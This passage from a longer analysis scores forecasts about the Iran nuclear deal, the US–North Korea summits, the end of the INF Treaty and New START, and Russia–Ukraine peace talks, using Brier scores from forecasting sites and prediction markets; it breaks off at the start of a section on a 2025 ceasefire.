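Joe Biden promised during the 2020 campaign to rejoin the deal if Iran complied with it again. Three forecasting sites asked whether this would happen by the end of 2021, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States return to compliance* (2020), Metaculus' *Will the US rejoin the Iran Nuclear Deal before 2022?* and Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will the U.S. officially rejoin the JCPOA?* (2021). Metaculus and Good Judgment Open asked the same about 2022, in *Will the US rejoin the Iran Nuclear Deal before 2023?* and *Before 1 January 2023, will the US officially rejoin the JCPOA?* (2022). The United States did not rejoin in either year.

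| Deadline | Site | Forecasters | Final crowd forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 257 | 56% | 0.31 |
| End of 2021 | Metaculus | 165 | 20% | 0.04 |
| End of 2021 | Good Judgment Open | 193 | 0% | 0.00 |
| End of 2022 | Metaculus | 60 | 30% | 0.09 |
| End of 2022 | Good Judgment Open | 114 | 0.35% | 0.00 |

The differences in the table mostly reflect when each site stopped taking forecasts. RAND's question closed on 1 June 2021, seven months before the deadline and less than three weeks before Iran elected a more hardline president. Good Judgment Open took forecasts until the last day, when it was clear that the United States had not rejoined. The Metaculus crowd's baseline score on the 2021 question was only 7.6, about what a constant forecast of 47% would have earned, so the crowd probably agreed with RAND's users for much of the year.

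These forecasts were too high but understandable. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, and by March 2022 they had produced a nearly final text, according to Crisis Group. That August the European Union presented a "final" draft. Josep Borrell, its foreign policy chief, tweeted that everything negotiable "has been negotiated" and that each remaining point needed a political decision in the capitals, according to The Iran Primer. The governments never made those decisions. Unlike in 2015, a nearly finished text was not a good sign that a deal was weeks away.

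### UN sanctions and the strikes of 2025

By 2023 the deal was still in place, but Iran had breached several limits, stopped implementing its nuclear commitments and restricted monitoring. RAND's forecasting site, then called INFER, asked whether Iran would formally leave the deal before 2025. The crowd gave this an 11% chance. Frick (2023) asked four experts about this figure in *What's next for the Iran nuclear deal?* Two thought it too high, one thought it about right, and one preferred 25–30%. The crowd also gave a 3% chance that, by the end of 2024, a remaining party would use "snapback", a procedure that let any of them restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto in the Security Council.

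By September 2024 both figures were 1%, and neither event happened before the deadline. But France, Britain and Germany used snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so was due to expire on 18 October, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran then declared that the deal no longer bound it.

One expert had told Frick that Iran might trigger snapback by enriching uranium to 90% or, less certainly, by sending ballistic missiles to Russia. Snapback's expiry date mattered at least as much, and it was in the original agreement, so a forecaster in 2023 could have predicted that the chance of snapback would be highest in the autumn of 2025. An accurate forecast for the end of 2024 did not cover that risk. The experts correctly named the 2024 US election as the biggest unknown.

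Trump returned to office and opened new talks with Iran in 2025, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025), the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance of a deal before August. This was right, but by then the war had interrupted the talks. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the Israeli Defense Forces (IDF) attempt to execute a military strike*, 45 forecasters had put the chance of an Israeli strike before November at 54%. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

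*TRIP Snap Poll 23 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025) gives the results of TRIP's poll of 753 scholars from 18 to 22 June, and this time some of the questions can be scored. Trump had demanded that Iran dismantle its nuclear programme, and 90% of the scholars thought it would refuse. When asked whether the United States would then use force, 32% said yes, 20% said no, and 48% said they didn't know, so their answers can't be scored. On average, the same scholars put the chance that US forces would become directly engaged within a year at 54%. US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, the last day of the poll. The average probability has a Brier score of 0.21, the same as the Good Judgment Open crowd's.

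The scholars also gave a 67% chance that the current Iranian regime would still be in power a year later. When the year ended, the government remained, but the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, was dead.

### The war and the memorandum of 2026

Khamenei died in the opening strikes of a second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Four days earlier, traders had put the chance of a US strike by that date at about 17.5%, according to Quotient, a site that rates commentators' predictions. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.68. Quotient rates the Iran analyst Trita Parsi highly because he had been warning since mid-January that war was imminent, but it singled him out only after the war had begun.

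The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. On 13 May a contract on a US–Iran nuclear deal before 2027 traded at 54%, according to Prediction Hunt's *US-Iran Nuclear Deal Sits at 54% as Trump Weighs Strikes*. At about the same time, the Polymarket contract *US-Iran nuclear deal by May 31* stood at 8%. If a deal had stayed equally likely from week to week, an 8% chance in the second half of May would have implied about a two-thirds chance by the end of the year, so the two prices were roughly consistent.

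In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, which Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates to 18 June. It committed them to end the war and to negotiate a final agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions within 60 days. Because it postponed the nuclear terms, PredictSix's *Will Iran and US announce by 6/19 that they have agreed* (2026) resolved "no". RAND's 2025 rules would also have excluded the memorandum, since they did not count memorandums or frameworks. Forecasters who expected "a US–Iran agreement" in 2026 were therefore right, even though the two countries have not yet reached a nuclear deal.

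The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an agreement, and unlike the missed deadlines of 2014 and 2015, this one was not followed by a deal. On 9 November, Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, described Trump's clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major conflict. Three days later, Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)).

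In early December the talks remained stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. An Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz was closed and that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the June memorandum was still available as a basis for talks. If the year ends without a nuclear deal, the 54% price from May will have a Brier score of 0.29.

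Forecasts about Iran's nuclear programme have also become harder to check. Until 2018, inspectors could tell whether Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 the IAEA was still asking for access to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to store its most highly enriched uranium.

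## The US–North Korea summits of 2018 and 2019

On 10 May 2018, President Trump announced that he would meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore on 12 June. Fuchs and Bard (2018) pointed out in *Making Sense of the Trump-Kim Summit* that sitting leaders of the two countries had never met, and that every earlier attempt to halt North Korea's weapons programmes had failed. Anyone relying on that record would have been wrong to expect no meeting, since Trump and Kim met three times, but right to expect that North Korea would keep its weapons.

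### From threats to an invitation

In 2017 North Korea tested three intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". In Good Judgment Open's *When will a confrontation involving the national military forces of North Korea* (2017), which opened that November, forecasters estimated when a clash with South Korea, Japan or the United States would next kill someone. No such clash occurred before 1 October 2018, the latest date in the question's options. Three weeks before opening that question, the site had opened *Will Kim Jong-un and Moon Jae-in meet before 1 November 2018?* (2017). Kim and Moon, the South Korean president, met in April 2018, and the crowd's final forecast was 90%. Someone who expected 2018 to be like 2017 would have done well on the question about deaths but badly on the one about a meeting.

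Trump's decision in March 2018 to accept a meeting "stunned the world", according to Fortune's *Trump Has Agreed to Meet North Korea's Kim Jong Un* (2018), and the reactions of North Korea watchers ranged from optimism to alarm. War still seemed possible, and later that month a Metaculus user posted *Will the US launch a nuclear first-strike on N. Korea in 2018?*, calling Trump's acceptance "surprising" and his new national security adviser, John Bolton, "notoriously hawkish".

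From 21 March, 360 people made 1,714 forecasts on Good Judgment Open's question *Will President Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un meet* (2018), which had a deadline of 1 July. The crowd did not at first expect a meeting, according to InsideHook's *The "Herd" Didn't Think the Trump-Kim Summit Would Happen*. The crowd's final forecast was 100%, but both men were already in Singapore by then.

Forecasters also had to say where the leaders would meet. The options included ten places, among them Mongolia, Sweden and international waters, but not Singapore, so the correct answer was "somewhere not listed above". Trump did not name Singapore until 50 days into the 82-day question. Asking about the place could give a better score to a forecaster who was less accurate about whether the leaders would meet. Suppose one forecaster gave a meeting a 60% chance, split equally between South Korea, the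 border zone and an unlisted place, and another gave it a 40% chance, all on an unlisted place. On a yes/no question, the first would have had the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.36. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors on all the options, and under it the second would have had the better score, 0.72 against 0.88.

### The cancellation

On 22 May Trump said there was "a very substantial chance" that the summit would not work out (Davies 2018, *President Trump Casts Doubt on North Korea Summit*). He cancelled it two days later, said on 25 May that it could still take place on the original date (Fortune 2018, *Trump Pivots Again and Says Kim Jong Un Summit 'Could' Happen*), and confirmed it on 1 June.

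The best evidence of how forecasters reacted comes from Metaculus' *Will Kim Jong-un meet the head of government from any G7 nation* (2018), which opened on 26 May with a deadline of 15 June. Trump was the only G7 leader likely to meet Kim in that time, so the question was in effect whether the summit would go ahead. The 145 forecasters ended at 96%, but their baseline score, averaged over the question's 17 days, was only 11.6. A constant forecast of 54% would have scored about the same, and a constant 96% would have scored 94.

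That low average implies that the crowd was very doubtful at first. If it had jumped to 96% when Trump confirmed the summit on 1 June, its earlier forecasts would have been around 19%. More probably, it started somewhat higher and climbed gradually.

Believing the cancellation hurt a forecaster's score more on questions that were open for less time. For a forecaster who gave the summit a 30% chance between 24 May and 1 June and a 70% chance at all other times, those eight days would have raised the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 on Good Judgment Open's 82-day question, treated as a simple yes/no. The Metaculus question opened during those eight days, and the six that remained would have raised the score to 0.23.

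A forecast of 30% that week may have been reasonable. Trump had cancelled the meeting in writing, and if leaders revive about three in ten such meetings, 30% was correct. SinoInsider, a consultancy on Chinese politics, says it still expected the meeting to take place in June after the cancellation. It also forecast complete denuclearisation and peace on the Korean peninsula by 2021.

### What the leaders would agree

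Most specialists expected far less. Kliment, in *So Trump and Kim Walk Into a Bar*, considered it an open question whether the two would meet, but called a demand that Kim give up all his weapons a non-starter. Crisis Group warned that the obstacles to negotiating a complete disarmament plan "could be prohibitive". On the eve of the summit, LaForge and Trevisan (2018) inferred from web traffic that experts doubted it would produce meaningful results. Web traffic is a very indirect measure of opinion, but their inference matched what the experts were writing.

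The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the most detailed public forecast in Politico Magazine's *A Bettor's Guide to the Trump-Kim Summit* (2018), published two days before the summit. He ruled out both a walkout and a working agreement with a schedule for removing every weapon. He expected the leaders to sign a statement of broad principles, leave the details to their officials and declare victory. In April, some hawkish experts in Washington had bet him that there would be a full disarmament deal. In the week before the summit, several of them emailed him to ask if they could get out of their bets at a reduced payoff.

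The outcome was close to what Allison described. Kim committed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", with no timetable, inspections or definition of denuclearization. Allison also expected the leaders to announce a summit with South Korea on formally ending the Korean War, but they did not. He did not foresee Trump's promise to suspend military exercises with South Korea.

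A question on whether Kim would "agree to denuclearise" in 2018 could therefore have resolved "yes", even though he gave up no weapons. He also repeated a promise that earlier North Korean governments had made and broken.

### The January 2019 assessment and the Hanoi summit

On 29 January 2019, a month before the second summit, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate. In his *Annual Threat Assessment Opening Statement* (Coats, 2019), he said North Korea was "unlikely to completely give up its nuclear weapons and production capabilities", because its leaders saw them as critical to the regime's survival. He acknowledged that North Korea had not tested a nuclear device or a nuclear-capable missile for more than a year and had dismantled some of its nuclear infrastructure. But he said the agencies had also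 observed activity inconsistent with full disarmament.

This judgement has held up, but it is hard to score because it had no deadline and "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45% on the official US scale. That range gives a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.20, but Coats probably meant a much lower chance that North Korea would disarm completely. A reader who took the official meaning literally would have been more hopeful than most specialists were.

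Other forecasts for 2019 were too vague to be proved wrong. A research institute attached to South Korea's foreign ministry predicted a "watershed" year in which the countries involved would step up their efforts, "whether fruitful or not", according to The Korea Times' *Think tank* (2018).

Trump and Kim met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February. Kim offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where North Korea makes fuel for its weapons, in return for relief from the main sanctions, and Trump refused. The two sides had planned to sign an agreement but left without one. "Sometimes you have to walk", Trump told reporters (Good Morning America, 2019). Forecasters who trusted the official schedule would have been wrong. Coats had also said that North Korea was using diplomacy to ease the pressure of sanctions, which matches what Kim asked for in Hanoi.

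Five days before that summit, Good Judgment Open (2019) opened a question about possible outside inspections at Yongbyon. It resolved "no" that October, with 377 forecasters at 0%.

A forecast that North Korea would not disarm was better than a forecast that the talks would achieve nothing. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019) hearing in March, a senator said the two summits had brought North Korea's disarmament no closer, but welcomed 15 months without nuclear or missile tests. North Korea began testing short-range missiles again that May, but it launched no ICBM in 2019. The final forecast of a launch in Good Judgment Open's *Will North Korea launch an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM)* (2018), which ran until the end of that year, was 5%.

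The third meeting, like the first, was a surprise. On 30 June 2019, during a visit to South Korea, Trump met Kim at the border at short notice to try to revive the talks. Their negotiators met in Stockholm on 5 October. North Korea announced the same day that the talks had failed, while the US State Department called the discussions good.

Good Judgment Open's *Will President Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un meet* (2020) was about whether the two would meet again before 2021, and they did not. According to Fortune (2025), there was widespread speculation in October 2025, before Trump's first trip to Asia since returning to office, that he would see Kim again. He left South Korea without doing so.

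### Insight or habit

PBS NewsHour's *Spy agencies doubt North Korea will give up nuclear weapons* (2019) pointed out that Coats's scepticism matched the intelligence agencies' long-held view. A critic could say that the specialists had only forecast no change, which would also have been right about the Six-Party talks in the ACE tournament, and that their forecast shows no understanding of North Korea.

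The record of failure alone doesn't explain how pessimistic the specialists were. North Korea had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 1992, 1994, 2005 and 2012, and each agreement broke down. The rule used earlier for events that have not happened in n attempts gives a fifth agreement a 1/6 chance (17%) of succeeding. Optimists had reasons to go higher. *Beyond Optimism and Skepticism about North Korean Denuclearization* describes President Moon's peace initiative as an attempt to learn from those failures and do some things differently. Specialists who called disarmament a non-starter evidently put the chance well below 17%, so they must also have relied on something else, mainly their view that Kim would not risk his survival.

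North Korea's failure to disarm, like any single outcome, is only weak evidence of whether they were right to be so confident. It was only about 1.2 times as likely if the chance of disarmament was 2% as if it was 17%.

The same person's forecasts of events that did happen are more informative. The table lists the crowd questions for which a no-change forecast can be checked. All but the G7 question are from Good Judgment Open, including *Before 1 January 2019, will South Korean President Moon Jae-in visit Pyongyang?* (2018).

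| Question | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Was "no change" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Moon meet before November 2018 | 90% | Yes | No |
| Trump and Kim meet before July 2018 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Kim meets a G7 leader before 15 June 2018 | 96% | Yes | No |
| Moon visits Pyongyang before 2019 | 93% | Yes | No |
| North Korea launches an ICBM before 2020 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Yongbyon question, to October 2019 | 0% | No | Yes |
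| Trump and Kim meet again before 2021 | 0% | No | Yes |

The final forecasts make forecasters look more accurate because most were made in the last days before each question closed. Forecasts from the opening week would be a fairer test. The table does show that someone who always expected no change would have predicted none of the 2018 meetings.

Scoring forecasts of the summit and of disarmament together would therefore show whether a forecaster was habitually pessimistic or optimistic. Someone who gave the summit 10% and disarmament 2% would have an average Brier score of 0.41. An optimist who gave 95% and 80% would score 0.32, and someone who gave 70% and 2% would score 0.05. Allison's published forecasts fit this last pattern. In April, when the meeting was still uncertain, he predicted that the leaders would announce a "big win" built on general principles. In December 2018 The National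 Interest's *North Korea* (2018) collected predictions for 2019 from 27 specialists. Comparing these with the same people's earlier predictions about the summit would test forecasters other than Allison.

Forecasters could also say in advance what would change their minds, such as Kim giving inspectors a full list of his nuclear sites or shipping some plutonium abroad. A specialist who would raise the chance of disarmament from 2% to 15% after such a step has a view of how disarmament would begin, while one who would stay at 2% whatever happened is predicting failure out of habit. North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site on 24 May 2018, the day Trump cancelled the summit, but a government that meant to keep its weapons could have done that too.

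A record of recognising real disarmament would be the strongest evidence, but there are hardly any cases. Allison counts only South Africa as having developed nuclear weapons and then eliminated them. The closest Cold War parallel gives pessimists a reason for caution. US officials in 1981 also had good reasons to think that Moscow would never accept the zero option, and they were right until the Soviet leadership changed. A similar change in North Korea could be decades away, since Kim was 34 at the time of the Singapore summit.

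## US–Russian nuclear treaties from the INF withdrawal to the end of New START

The INF Treaty, which US officials in 1981 had thought Moscow would never accept, lasted more than thirty years. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and had no end date, so it would continue if neither government acted. By 2018 the only other treaty still limiting US and Russian nuclear forces was New START, signed in 2010. It capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 and would expire in February 2021 unless both governments extended it.

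### Leaving the INF Treaty

The United States had for years accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (5 October 2018), Russia showed little sign of admitting that the missile could fly far enough to be banned, and the United States would not move forward on arms control until the issue was resolved.

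On 20 October President Trump announced that he would "terminate" the treaty, which the Arms Control Association (2019) calls a sudden decision. The treaty had been in force for thirty years, so the rule used earlier for events that have not happened in n attempts gives a 1/32 chance (3%) of an exit in the following year. The Russian missile and the appointment of John Bolton as national security adviser justified a higher figure, but nobody seems to have published one.

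After Trump announced the withdrawal, the timetable was public. The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply in December 2018 and formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later. Metaculus posted *Will the INF treaty functionally continue past 2025?* after the announcement. A treaty with more members or slightly different terms would have counted as a continuation, so the question was mostly about a successor. The RAND Forecasting Initiative seems to have had no question on either the INF treaty or New START.

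The closest thing to an advance forecast of the withdrawal was a question about talks. Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States* (2018), which opened six months before Trump's announcement, asked whether talks on a new, extended or modified nuclear treaty would begin before 1 October 2019. The 519 forecasters ended at 1%, and no talks began. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2019) gives an earlier forecast on the same question. On 8 February 2019, superforecasters put the chance of no talks at 91.7%, and their confidence had been rising since October. They reasoned that the Trump administration, and Bolton in particular, opposed bilateral arms control with Russia. The 91.7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.007, but it doesn't show whether they had foreseen the withdrawal.

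### Extending New START

The same reasoning worked less well a year later. In March 2020, Good Judgment Open's *Will formal negotiations between Russia and the United States* (2020) asked whether talks on extending, modifying or replacing New START would begin before October. The crowd's final forecast was 40%, and the question resolved "yes" on 22 June. By then Bolton had left the White House and the treaty had less than eight months to run. The Moscow Times (2020) reported on the talks two days before they opened, so some forecasters probably either had not updated their forecasts or doubted that the meeting would count as "formal negotiations".

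The article also called the US election a possible "wild card" for the treaty, because Joe Biden would have only days to act if he won. Metaculus opened the question *Will the New START nuclear arms control agreement be extended or replaced* (2020) that August. When it closed on 29 November, the forecast from 53 forecasters was 70%. The two governments agreed on an extension the following January, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.09.

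The closing date helps to show how much of the forecast came from the election. The probability of an extension before the vote was

P(Biden wins) × P(extension if Biden wins) + P(Trump wins) × P(extension if Trump wins).

During the campaign, superforecasters gave Biden a 78% chance of winning, according to Good Judgment's *Biden Has 78% Chance of Winning Presidency, Forecasters Say*. Almost four weeks after he won, the Metaculus crowd gave a New START extension a 70% chance, so it still saw a 30% chance of failure for reasons other than the election result. If 70% was also its estimate for a Biden presidency before the vote, and an extension under Trump had a 15% chance, the overall probability before the vote was 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.15, or 58%. On those figures, Biden's victory raised the probability by only 12 points. If an extension had depended on the election alone, the right forecast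 would have risen from 78% before the vote to nearly 100% after it.

Some of those reasons were sound. The Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden* pointed out that Biden would have 16 days between his inauguration and the treaty's expiry. Russian officials also warned that time might run out, according to Reif and Bugos (2021), in *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears*. But Biden had said he would seek an extension, and Russia was offering five years without conditions. A forecaster who trusted these statements could have put the chance of an extension at 90% in November and scored 0.01.

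On 26 January 2021, six days after Biden took office, the United States and Russia agreed to extend New START, after numerous failed attempts under Trump (Baklitskiy (2021), in *A New Start for Arms Control?*). Metaculus resolved its question the next day. The governments completed the exchange of documents a week later, two days before the treaty was due to expire.

Good Judgment Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S* (2021) opened on 8 January, and its crowd's final forecast was 100%. The four participants who tied for most accurate beat the median forecaster by only 0.002 in the site's comparison, which suggests that the median was near certainty for most of the question's 26 days. The crowd was evidently much more confident in January than the Metaculus crowd had been in November, although the election result had not changed.

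### Russia's suspension

In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, AlyssaStevens (2022) asked Metaculus users whether Russia would withdraw from New START before 2023. The 255 forecasters gave a final forecast of 1%, and Russia did not withdraw. Their baseline score of 82.7 is about what a constant forecast of 11% would have earned.

On 21 February 2023, 52 days after the question's deadline, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. That ended inspections and data exchanges, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. A question about withdrawal would have resolved "no" even with a deadline three years later. Nobody seems to have asked a forecasting question about suspension beforehand, although Russia had suspended its participation in the INF Treaty in 2019.

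There were public warning signs before Russia suspended New START. The two countries had paused inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, as a speaker at Brookings (2023) recounted. Moscow complained that sanctions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, and an expert on War on the Rocks' *The Warcast* called its wish to settle this first "quite reasonable". Russia then cancelled a meeting of the treaty's commission, where the two sides could have settled it. On 3 February 2023 the head of the Arms Control Association (2023) was still urging Russia to resume inspections and negotiate a successor. Putin suspended Russia's participation 18 days later, when specialists had been treating the dispute as one about how to get inspections and meetings going again.

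Without inspections, it became hard to establish whether Russia was within the treaty's limits. In December 2024, 35 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US claim that Russia has exceeded New START treaty limits* gave a 19% chance that the US would make this claim before 2025. The US compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The report apparently came out after the deadline, and "may have" is not clearly a claim, so the answer was probably "no" even though US officials suspected a breach.

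### Expiry

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, so once it was extended in February 2021, its last day was known to be 5 February 2026. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons called the expiry "a foregone conclusion" (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026)). Keeping the treaty in force would probably have required a new two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which VCDNP's *End of New START*, from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, rated unlikely.

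Yet in mid-October 2025, 71 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance that New START would be "renewed until at least February 5, 2027". They were probably thinking of a looser arrangement. In September the Kremlin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without inspections, and Trump had said it "sounds like a good idea". The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1981, when they agreed to observe SALT II, an arms treaty that neither had ratified. The 45% is defensible if informal observance counts as renewal, but a forecaster who read "renewed" as a legal term would have said about 1%.

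Metaculus forecasters also put the chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange by 2035 at 3%, whether or not New START was renewed or replaced. The two conditional questions drew only 18 and 27 forecasters, and rounding to whole percentages would hide an increase from 2.6% to 3.4%. Still, forecasters did not expect the treaty to have a large effect on the risk it was meant to reduce.

In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026)). Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026) cites an Axios report from the treaty's last day that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to a deal to keep observing the limits, subject to both presidents' approval. The treaty lapsed without a deal. The 45% forecast has a Brier score of 0.20.

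### Since February 2026

Six days after the expiry, Russia pledged to respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). The United States made no matching promise. Trump turned down Putin's offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By December 2026, the United States had not begun negotiations with Russia or China. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Russia and the United States are staying within the limits, because the last public Russian figures date from September 2022.

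Traders did not expect a quick replacement for New START. In mid-May, Polymarket traders put the chance of a US–Russian agreement on nuclear arms by 30 June at 6%. A framework or memorandum would have counted, but the deadline passed without either.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in an 80-minute meeting at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) had described the prospects for cuts as low. The three leaders announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The five officially recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

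Small changes in position may matter more than the statement. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump said that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Abdalla (2026) reported in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* that Trump afterwards claimed "incredible inroads" while casting doubt on any US reductions. In 2020 a Chinese defence analyst had told reporters that China would "never" join US–Russian disarmament negotiations. That prediction has not been disproved since Shenzhen, because negotiations have not started. A question on whether the three countries would "begin nuclear talks" in 2026 would be hard to resolve.

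### A successor treaty or an arms race

Most expert commentary on New START looked towards either a successor treaty or a build-up. In October 2020, Vaddi and Acton (2020) urged the two governments to extend the treaty and start work on its successor as soon as possible, but this was advice and it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. Evgeny Buzhinsky did make a prediction. He told Russia's PIR Center (2025) that the two sides had decided to begin negotiating a new treaty, which would take at least a year, but they never began. After New START expired, a contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations was optimistic because of reports that the governments would develop a follow-on agreement, but ten months later none was being negotiated.

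Sceptics' forecasts were more accurate. Benson (2026) reported in The Moscow Times that experts thought it unwise to bet on a three-way deal. More than three years before New START expired, Re: Russia's *Nuclear Non-Deterrence* (2022) said it was "quite possible" that 2026 would leave the two largest arsenals without mutual controls for the first time since 1972. That was right, though "quite possible" could mean anything from 20% to 70%. The article also said a new arms race was likely to follow.

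Predictions of an arms race are harder to judge. Nine months before the treaty ended, a Meduza (2025) headline announced that one had already begun. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball 2026) warned of "unconstrained global nuclear competition". Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US negotiators on New START, told senators that Russia could quickly get ahead in adding warheads to its missiles (Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). But the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich told the PIR Center (2026) that "catastrophe" was probably too strong a word. *The INF Treaty* (Lanoszka 2019) had argued after the INF withdrawal that tight budgets and the military situation in Europe would restrain an arms race there.

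On Manifold's *Will the US and Russia start a new nuclear arms race*, about 20 people trading play money put the chance of one before 2028 at 33% in March 2026 and 30% in April. The contract requires a sustained increase by both countries that marks "a clear departure from pre-2026 patterns", and someone will have to judge what counts as clear. The nuclear powers were already modernising their forces while New START was in effect, so new missiles alone would not show that its end had caused a build-up. A question about whether either country had deployed more than 1,550 warheads by a given date would be more precise, but without data exchanges its answer might come only from intelligence estimates.

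### Was collapse easier to foresee?

Six of the forecasts above have a date, a probability and an outcome. The 40% forecast for the 2020 talks, for example, has a Brier score of (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and a log score of −ln(0.40) = 0.92.

| Question | Date of forecast | "Yes" | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks begin before October 2019 | 8 February 2019 | 8.3% | No | 0.007 | 0.09 |
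| Talks begin before October 2020 | June 2020 | 40% | Yes | 0.360 | 0.92 |
| New START extended or replaced by 5 February 2021 | 29 November 2020 | 70% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| Russia withdraws before 2023 | End of 2022 | 1% | No | 0.000 | 0.01 |
| New START renewed to February 2027 | October 2025 | 45% | No | 0.203 | 0.60 |
| US–Russian nuclear deal by 30 June 2026 | May 2026 | 6% | No | 0.004 | 0.06 |
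| Average | | | | 0.111 | 0.34 |

The average Brier score of 0.111 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% or the 0.33 from always forecasting 0%, which would be wrong on two of the six questions. Over half of the error comes from the 2020 talks. Different crowds made the forecasts over different horizons, and six questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

The average score was 0.071 on the three occasions when no talks, renewal or deal came, and 0.225 on the two when one did. Failure therefore looks easier to foresee, but always forecasting "no deal" would have scored a perfect 0 on the first group. Forecasters showed the opposite pattern on New START's two expiry dates, scoring better on the extension (0.09) than on the final expiry (0.20), although the extension needed action by two governments and the expiry needed none. However, they were forecasting only about ten weeks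 ahead for the extension, compared with about sixteen for the expiry.

The table omits the INF withdrawal and the 2023 suspension of New START because nobody seems to have put a probability on either beforehand. In both cases, one president could act alone at any time and had complained publicly for months or years. A forecaster could have known that the risk was high, but not in which month the president would act. Each decision became easy to predict only after it was announced, and by then it was more useful to forecast the other government's response.

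## Ceasefire and peace talks between Russia and Ukraine

Thousands of people have put a probability on a ceasefire in Ukraine, whereas nobody seems to have put one on the end of the INF Treaty beforehand. About 1,800 forecasters answered one Metaculus question on whether a ceasefire would come before 2026. Polymarket traders exchanged $73.8 million on the same event, according to Accrue, a site that lists the market's contracts. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counts 46 Polymarket contracts on the war's diplomacy between January 2025 and January 2026. As of early December 2026, the war continues, and the longest general truce has lasted three days.

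### Istanbul, the grain deal and the years without talks

Russian and Ukrainian delegations began talks in Belarus within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022 and met in Istanbul at the end of March. Ukraine offered to stay out of NATO in return for security guarantees from other states. The negotiators exchanged draft treaties but disagreed about territory, the size of Ukraine's army and what the guarantors would do if Russia attacked again. The talks broke off that spring.

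That July, the two governments reached a deal in Istanbul that let ships carry grain from three Ukrainian ports. Each signed its own document with Turkey and the United Nations, so that neither had to sign with the other. A forecasting question on whether Russia and Ukraine would "sign an agreement" in 2022 could therefore have resolved either way. Russia left the grain deal a year later.

In November 2022, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 55% chance that Russia and Ukraine would not announce peace within 24 months, according to a list in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The two sides did not make peace or hold direct peace talks in that time. The implied 45% chance of peace has a Brier score of 0.20 and is equivalent to a chance of about 26% per year.

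### A ceasefire in 2025

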